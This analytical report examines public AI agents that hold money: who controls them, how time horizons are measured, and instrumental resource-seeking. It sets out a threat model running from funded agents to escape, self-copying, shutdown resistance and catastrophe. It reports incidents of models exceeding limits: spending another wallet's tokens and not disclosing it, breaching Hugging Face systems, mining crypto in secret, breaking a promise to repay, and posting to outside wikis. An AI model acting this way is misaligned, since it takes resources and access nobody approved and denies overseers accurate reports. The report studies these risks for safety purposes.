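The third measurement bears most directly on who decides what an agent does. Jin and colleagues sampled identities that offered tools to other agents, linked them to 605 wallets, and found that 445 of the wallets sent at least one successful transaction between January and August. These wallets made 87,359 transactions in total, and 76 wallets, all on the network Celo, made 43% of them. The researchers could not classify 52% of the transactions. Most of the rest involved moving tokens, permitting other software to spend them, or exchanging one token for another.

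The researchers warn that a transaction from a linked wallet does not prove that an agent started it. When an identity had no separate agent wallet, they used the registered owner's address, so some of the activity they measured may be people trading with their own money.

A blockchain can show that a payment was signed with the right key, when it was sent, how much it was for and where the money went. It can also show that a wallet required two signatures, but not whether the model proposed the payment, a script triggered it or a person clicked a button. Finding that out requires records from the agent's scaffold, which the operator usually controls.

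### Who controls what in five cases

The six questions at the start of the report let readers compare agents without giving each a single autonomy score. "Probably" marks an inference from the operator's setup.

| Case | Who chose the goal? | Who approves actions? | Who holds the keys? | Who pays for computing? | Who repairs failures? | Who can stop it? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
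| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, influenced by the bot's own text | Ayrey, for posts | Ayrey, later a foundation | Probably Ayrey, later the foundation | Ayrey | Ayrey, the foundation, X | How many draft replies Ayrey rejected |
| AI Village | Usually staff | Staff, for contacting strangers | Agents and probably staff | Sage | Staff, sometimes other agents | Staff, model suppliers | How much staff messages change the results |
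| Lobstar Wilde | Pash, though accounts of the goal differ | Apparently nobody | Scaffold and Pash | Probably Pash | Pash | Pash, X, model supplier | Whether lost memory caused the large transfer |
| Trading fleets | DXRG, with users choosing the style | Nobody, for each trade | Probably DXRG's software, though owners could withdraw | Probably DXRG | Probably DXRG | DXRG, and owners by withdrawing | How many trades followed a user's specific request |
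| Typical Moltbook agent | Operator, plus Moltbook's checklist | Usually nobody | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, Moltbook, model supplier | Whether a person wrote a given post |

The agents differ most clearly in who approves their actions. Ayrey checked every post, while the trading agents made thousands of decisions that nobody reviewed. But the trading agents could only buy, sell or wait, and a Village agent can use almost any website, so it is hard to say which is more independent overall.

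In every case the operator can stop the agent, and no agent has shown that it could keep running against its operator's wishes. The absence of examples is only weak evidence that current models could not do this, because a public test would be risky.

These unknowns remain because operators hold most of the records that would resolve them, and few operators apart from the Village's staff have published theirs in full. Truth Terminal's rejected drafts would be especially useful because they would show how much of the bot's apparent personality came from Ayrey's choices.

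### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days.

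The number refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can run unattended. A model may finish a 27-hour task much faster than a person would, or work on it for days and fail.

In June 2026 the AI Village's agents ran for more than 300 agent-hours a week, with perhaps one to four steering messages from staff. That is roughly one message for every 75 to 300 agent-hours, well beyond 27, but nobody had checked whether those hours produced anything useful. Claude Opus 4.5's automated arithmetic exercises also needed no human help, but they were almost worthless.

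METR's tasks are mostly software work with a definite end and a checkable answer. An agent raising money or looking for readers has neither, and has to decide for itself whether to continue. METR has also found that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score. That finding is more relevant to public agents, but the 27-hour figure does not cover such tasks.

Public agents also face people who want them to fail. Succeeding half the time on very long tasks is impressive in a test, but an agent guarding money has to succeed nearly every time because a single mistake can be costly, as Freysa's was.

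A better measure of unattended operation would record how long an agent runs between human interventions, what it achieves in that time and what damage its mistakes do. The Village publishes enough of its chat and its agents' reasoning for someone to attempt this, but outsiders could not count the interventions for most Moltbook agents.

Agents with longer time horizons should still need fewer technical rescues, and Village agents now seldom get stuck on the web forms that stopped them in 2025. But longer time horizons don't necessarily improve the results of a public project. Models could complete much longer tasks by the Village's second fundraiser, yet they raised 74% less than in the first.

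## What the cases show about resource-seeking and existential risk

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Some researchers worry that an AI system could cause one while gathering money, computing power and influence for some other purpose. The money a public agent holds is not enough to count as early evidence of this danger, because a wallet balance doesn't show whether the agent gathered the money itself or why.

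### Why almost any goal could favour gathering resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted those tendencies. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) called the general idea instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Money would help an agent trying to cure malaria or one trying to count the grains of sand on a beach, even if neither valued money for its own sake.

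Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to. An agent could likewise seek money because it has good reasons to, without anything resembling greed.

Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to gather resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had made them properly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has a reason to keep checking as long as doing so has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

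Bostrom also limited the argument in a way that is important for today's agents. Gathering resources takes effort, so an agent that is bad at acquiring or using them may do better to work on its task instead.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding 1,000 readers for its newsletter, or 30% if it has $500 for advertising. Trying to raise the money takes time, which reduces both chances by a third, to about 6.7% and 20%. If the agent succeeds in raising the $500 with probability *q*, then fundraising is worthwhile when

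20*q* + 6.7(1 − *q*) > 10,

which requires *q* to be more than about 25%. A poor fundraiser should skip this step and write the newsletter, while a good one with exactly the same goal should raise the money first. An agent that never seeks money may therefore just be bad at getting it, and its behaviour is a poor guide to what a more capable model would do.

Philosophers disagree about how widely the argument applies. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires. If rational, these agents were biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and give them more choices later. But Gallow found that such an agent was no more likely than not to act to acquire resources. The bias towards having more choices later gives Bostrom some support, since money usually provides them. Random desires are also a poor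 model of systems that companies train to complete tasks for customers, so learning how real agents behave largely requires observing them.

### Talking about money, gathering it on request and gathering it unprompted

Reports about public agents often conflate three behaviors: talking about wanting money, gathering money because somebody told the agent to, and gathering money unprompted because it would help with another goal. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted the third. Talk is weak evidence of it, because models learn from human writing, which is full of people who want money, and because operators can easily encourage such talk.

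| Case | What happened | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Asked for money in public, and strangers sent it | Talk, followed by gifts |
| AI Village fundraisers | Collected $2,494 for charities in two campaigns | Gathering on request |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Manifold | Borrowed 5,000 mana and refused to repay it | Gathering on request |
| Trading fleets, Claudius and Luna | Traded or ran shops | Gathering on request |
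| Lobstar Wilde | Received tokens and gave many away | Mostly gifts, though it may have had instructions to grow its wallet |
| Sigil Wen's agent | Supposedly pays for itself | Gathering by design, with no published accounts |
| AI Village park event | Recruited a volunteer to run the event | Unprompted gathering of help, within the task |

Truth Terminal's requests to Marc Andreessen for a new processor and some financial security brought in $50,000. This shows that a model's output can attract money, but not that the model had a plan the money would serve. The requests are close to what Bostrom's argument predicts, but Ayrey trained the model, chose among its replies, and had raised the subject of money himself in the post that Andreessen answered.

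An agent that gathers resources because it was told to can still do harm. Staff told Opus 4.6 to accumulate as much mana as possible, but they did not tell it to break a promise. Marino and Juels's main hypothetical example follows the same pattern. An operator tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme, which would have real victims. Such a case would show that an agent can choose terrible means to a goal it was given. It would be much weaker evidence about whether the agent would seek money if its goal were something else.

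When staff asked for a celebration in the park, the agents looked for a venue, guests and someone to help, as a human organiser would. Nobody had told them to gather these resources, but doing so was harmless. Such behaviour becomes worrying when an agent takes something without permission, acquires more than its task needs, or keeps resources after the task is over. None of the public agents is known to have done any of these things with real money in pursuit of a different goal. In the $5 experiment, most agents turned down money a user offered them, though mostly for reasons that had little to do with whether it would be useful.

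### Unprompted gathering in company training and tests

Clearer examples come from AI companies' own training and testing. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a research model had spent another account's tokens on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). On 26 June the model was updating a crypto trading prototype and needed to pay a network fee. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to spend any money it found. The model considered whether it was allowed to use the tokens and decided this was acceptable because they had no real-world value. It then reported that it had finished the task, without mentioning whose tokens it had spent. OpenAI discovered this on 25 September.

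This is a good example of unprompted resource gathering, since the model's goal was to finish some code and it acquired funds along the way. The gathering was also very limited, because the tokens are worthless outside testing and the published accounts do not describe the model taking more than it needed. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* states that the agent hid what it had done. OpenAI says more cautiously that the model "did not disclose" it, which leaves open whether the model meant to conceal the payment or just left it out of its summary.

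In July, OpenAI models taking part in cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that some agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Such access has many more uses than a few test tokens. OpenAI attributes the models' actions to attempts to complete the tests. If that is right, the models were pursuing their assigned goals by means that nobody had approved.

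Marino and Juels cite a stranger case, in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining turns computing power into money, so this looks like resource acquisition. But Marino and Juels do not identify a goal the money would have served. The agent may have been gathering funds for a purpose, or training may have produced this odd behavior without one.

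Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that a model might act outside its limits because developers reward models for being very aggressive about solving the problems they are given. Such a model might stop gathering resources once it finished its task, whereas an agent reasoning as Bostrom describes might keep a reserve. The incidents at OpenAI fit Wiblin's explanation at least as well as Bostrom's. They are still a problem, because an agent can do a lot of damage before it stops.

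### From a funded agent to a catastrophe

In their June 2026 review, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may have wallets, social-media accounts and other tools. Somebody could release one deliberately, or an agent built to provide an ordinary service could escape its restrictions and copy itself. Such an agent would still be far from causing a catastrophe. Getting from a funded agent to a catastrophe would take at least five steps.

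| Link | Public cases | Contained tests and company incidents | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gifts, and sales that did not cover costs | None that supported an agent | Months of costs paid by customers |
| Computing | Buying a server | Breaking into company systems | Holding on to enough computing while others try to cut it off |
| Copying | Buying a server and AI credits for a second agent | Making a running copy on the same machine | Copies spreading across outside servers faster than people remove them |
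| Resistance to shutdown | None | Getting out of isolated environments | Surviving a determined effort to stop it |
| Large-scale harm | None | Finding and exploiting unknown software flaws | Catastrophic damage |

**Income.** Public agents have received large gifts, but none has published accounts showing that it earned enough to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues list reliability over long periods as a central obstacle, because an agent builds on its own earlier outputs and small mistakes accumulate. Models have since improved a great deal at long tasks, but even an agent that does excellent work needs customers to earn an income.

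**Computing.** Agents can already buy computing with cryptocurrency, but the OpenAI incidents suggest they could also get it by breaking into other people's servers. An agent that did this would not need to earn money for computing, so agents' poor results at running shops and trading are less reassuring than they look. However, the servers' owners would have a strong reason to find the agent and remove it.

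**Copying.** Allen and colleagues cite research in which existing models created separate running copies of themselves on the same machine. They also cite a test of copying to outside servers, in which models managed many of the component tasks but not the whole process, and struggled especially with identity checks. The review therefore describes copying to outside servers as out of reach. That conclusion is now doubtful, because the models tested are well over a year old. Identity checks may still be a serious barrier, but they do not stop every agent, as Molty21's purchase of a server shows.

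An agent whose model runs on the supplier's computers can copy only its scaffold, memory and keys, and the supplier can cut off the original and every copy. An agent that runs on a downloadable model can copy the model too, but each copy then needs much more powerful hardware.

A group of copies can persist only if it replaces the ones that people take down, and money limits how fast it can do so. If a copy costs $50 to set up and lasts an average of ten days before somebody removes it, each copy needs to earn only about 21 cents an hour after running costs to maintain the group's numbers. A group that keeps losing money would eventually die out unless somebody funded it or it stole what it needed.

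**Resistance to shutdown.** Contained tests have shown some of the skills an AI agent would need to escape control. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had broken out of an isolated environment and found a way to email one of the researchers (Fortune, 2026). The researchers had told it to try to break out, so the escape is evidence of ability rather than inclination.

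Marino and Juels point out that stopping an agent may not be enough to prevent harm. An agent can publish a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and send money automatically. The contract generally keeps running after the agent is gone. A fraudulent contract could keep collecting money from victims, and one that offers a reward could keep paying people for doing something harmful.

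**Large-scale harm.** Allen and colleagues cite Mythos's ability to find and exploit previously unknown software flaws as a sign of how severe the harm from an uncontrollable agent could be. The Hugging Face breach was a real attack on an outside company. A catastrophe would require damage that humanity could not contain or recover from, and neither the public cases nor the tests come close to that.

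Multiplying the probabilities of these links together could be badly misleading. If each link had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole route would have a probability of about 3%, but an agent may be able to skip a link. An agent that steals computing power needs no income, and one that can attack important systems directly may not need copies. General improvements in models would also make several links more likely at once.

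### What cryptocurrency adds to the danger

Marino and Juels argue that agents with access to cryptocurrency create new kinds of danger, partly because outsiders struggle to block or trace their payments. Smart contracts could also help an agent recruit people who would never trust it, because the contract guarantees payment once the work is done. A supplier might not know that the customer was an AI.

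They even say that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, safety researchers' term for an ability that suggests a model could do great harm. That seems too broad. A new wallet is empty, and most of the public agents that got money into one received it from an operator or from strangers. Access matters much more once an agent can earn, attract or steal money.

Allen and colleagues share much of this concern, but the two papers are not fully independent, since Ari Juels co-wrote one and co-edited the other. They warn in their review that reputation systems react too late, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has hurt someone. They suggest spending limits and software that suspends an agent's permissions when its spending looks abnormal. These measures would help when an agent uses a wallet or service that enforces them, but an agent that holds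 its own key could try to avoid them.

It may also be unclear whom the authorities should hold responsible. Allen and colleagues explain that financial law generally applies to whoever operates a service, so the authorities may have nobody to act against if no person directs an agent's payments.

### How readily people fund and help agents

People who find the public cases alarming can point to how little the agents had to do to get money. Truth Terminal ran on a model that was far from the best available in 2024, and it obtained a grant and millions in tokens by writing amusing posts. An agent that can attract support like this does not need a successful business, which makes getting income a much easier step in the chain.

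Volunteers also hosted the AI Village's park event and helped its agents get past account checks, one of the barriers meant to limit an agent without an operator. All of them knew they were helping an AI. An agent that posed as a person or offered to pay might find more helpers.

Many people will let an agent handle their savings before there is good evidence that it can do this well, and the total is now much more than a novelty sum. The brokerage Robinhood reported in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by agents, holding more than $100 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026). That averages a little over $1,000 per account. The customers still own the money, and the figures do not cover how many accounts were active or profitable.

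On this view, it is not very reassuring that agents still need operators, because some operators, such as Sigil Wen and Ayrey, want their agents to become independent. A developer who receives a share of an agent's earnings would also have a financial reason to keep it running even if it behaved badly.

### Staging, speculation and dependence

The strongest sceptical reply is that the agents did much less than their audiences believed. Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts, and AI Digest supplied most of the Village's audience. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) examined crypto investment agents, including four projects that were unusually easy to observe and had public blockchain addresses. The paper could not verify for any of the four whether the agent carried out its own transactions or a person signed them.

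The same study covered more than 1,900 projects, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. Holders of their tokens lost $191.7 million in total, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains. This is a speculative market, in which a token's promoters can profit from claims of autonomy whether or not an agent is doing anything. Much of the money went to people who sold tokens at the right time, so agents couldn't use it.

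Much of the help also came from people who were speculating or drawn by the novelty, and the Village's second fundraiser did much worse than its first. To get steady support for years, an agent would need supporters with more dependable motives.

On this view, public agents are a kind of entertainment run by operators the audience doesn't see, and we learn more from them about people's taste for stories about AI than about AI itself. Sceptics can also point to the autonomy table, in which every agent depends on somebody who can stop it.

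The sceptics are right that the public cases give little evidence about what agents would seek by themselves, because nearly all the agents received gifts or followed instructions, and people selected or promoted much of what they did. But the cases do show that some people will help agents get resources. Some donors sent Truth Terminal money believing it was more independent than it was, and a truly autonomous agent could benefit from the same enthusiasm.

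The two sides disagree most about whether people would continue to help an agent that had become dangerous or had lost its operator. None of the public cases tests this. The donors and volunteers were helping agents with known operators and mostly harmless aims, so they had little reason to worry about what the agents would do next.

### The agents that people do not see

The public cases provide almost no evidence about how many agents are quietly gathering resources. Operators chose to display the public agents, and people heard about the ones that were funny, rich or strange. An agent trying to gather resources quietly would avoid such attention, so Truth Terminal and the AI Village would look the same whether there were a thousand hidden agents or none.

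A large amount of unsanctioned activity by AI agents can go unnoticed, as it did in mid-2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that in September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, the agents were trading answers to a timed test.

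Within hours, a volunteer began finding more sites by searching for names and phrases that the agents reused. His group reported likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a few posts, and many may turn out to be nothing. Volunteers could rarely tell who had run the agents. This kind of search can detect only agents that write in public and repeat themselves, so it would probably miss an agent that was trying hard to hide.

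Investigators may also lose one of their best sources of evidence, a model's written reasoning. OpenAI could explain why its model had spent the test tokens because the written reasoning showed the model considering whether it had permission. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the written reasoning of the company's newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Without such a record, an incident would be much harder to classify as unprompted gathering, confusion or an accident.

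Well-known cases such as Truth Terminal also exaggerate how easily an ordinary agent could find donors, because few people hear about the thousands of bots that asked for money and received nothing. This is a reason to worry less about agents that rely on gifts, but not about agents that steal or have a committed backer.

### Evidence that would change the assessment

Some of the events that attract the most attention would not help settle the matter, because they could happen whichever side is right. Another bot might ask for its freedom, for example, or another memecoin might make an agent rich on paper.

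These should raise concern:

- **An agent gathers more than its task needs and keeps the surplus.** A model that is only determined to finish its task has no use for leftover money. An agent reasoning as Bostrom describes would keep it for later.
- **Unprompted gathering becomes more common as models improve.** Researchers would have to give successive models the same tasks, with the same rules and the same money within reach. Bostrom's argument predicts a rise, because gathering is more often worthwhile for a capable agent. If better training is solving the problem, the rate should fall.
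- **An unknown agent pays its own way for several months.** Truth Terminal's wealth could have come entirely from fame and speculation, but steady payments from ordinary customers could not.
- **People continue to fund an agent after its operator disowns it.** If donors are only playing along with a harmless performance, most should stop when the operator asks them to. Continued support would show that an agent without an operator could find human allies.

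These should lower it:

- **Clear rules about permission hold up in repeated tests.** Omohundro expected AI systems to seek resources unless somebody counteracted the tendency, so it matters whether counteracting it works. Researchers could repeat a task like OpenAI's with a plain rule against using other people's funds. If 300 independent runs produced no violations, the true rate in that setting would probably be below 1%. The agents would have to believe that the situation was real, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.
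- **Searchers find planted agents but few others.** Investigators could secretly release 20 harmless agents that try to stay hidden. If searchers found 18 of the 20 and almost nothing else, hidden agents of that kind would probably be rare. Without the planted agents, nobody could tell whether an empty search meant that there was nothing to find or that the searchers were bad at finding it.
- **Support disappears when publicity does.** Researchers could run identical agents with and without a well-known organisation promoting them. If the unpromoted agents attracted almost no money or volunteers, the help that public agents received would mostly reflect their operators' reach, and an agent acting alone could not count on it.
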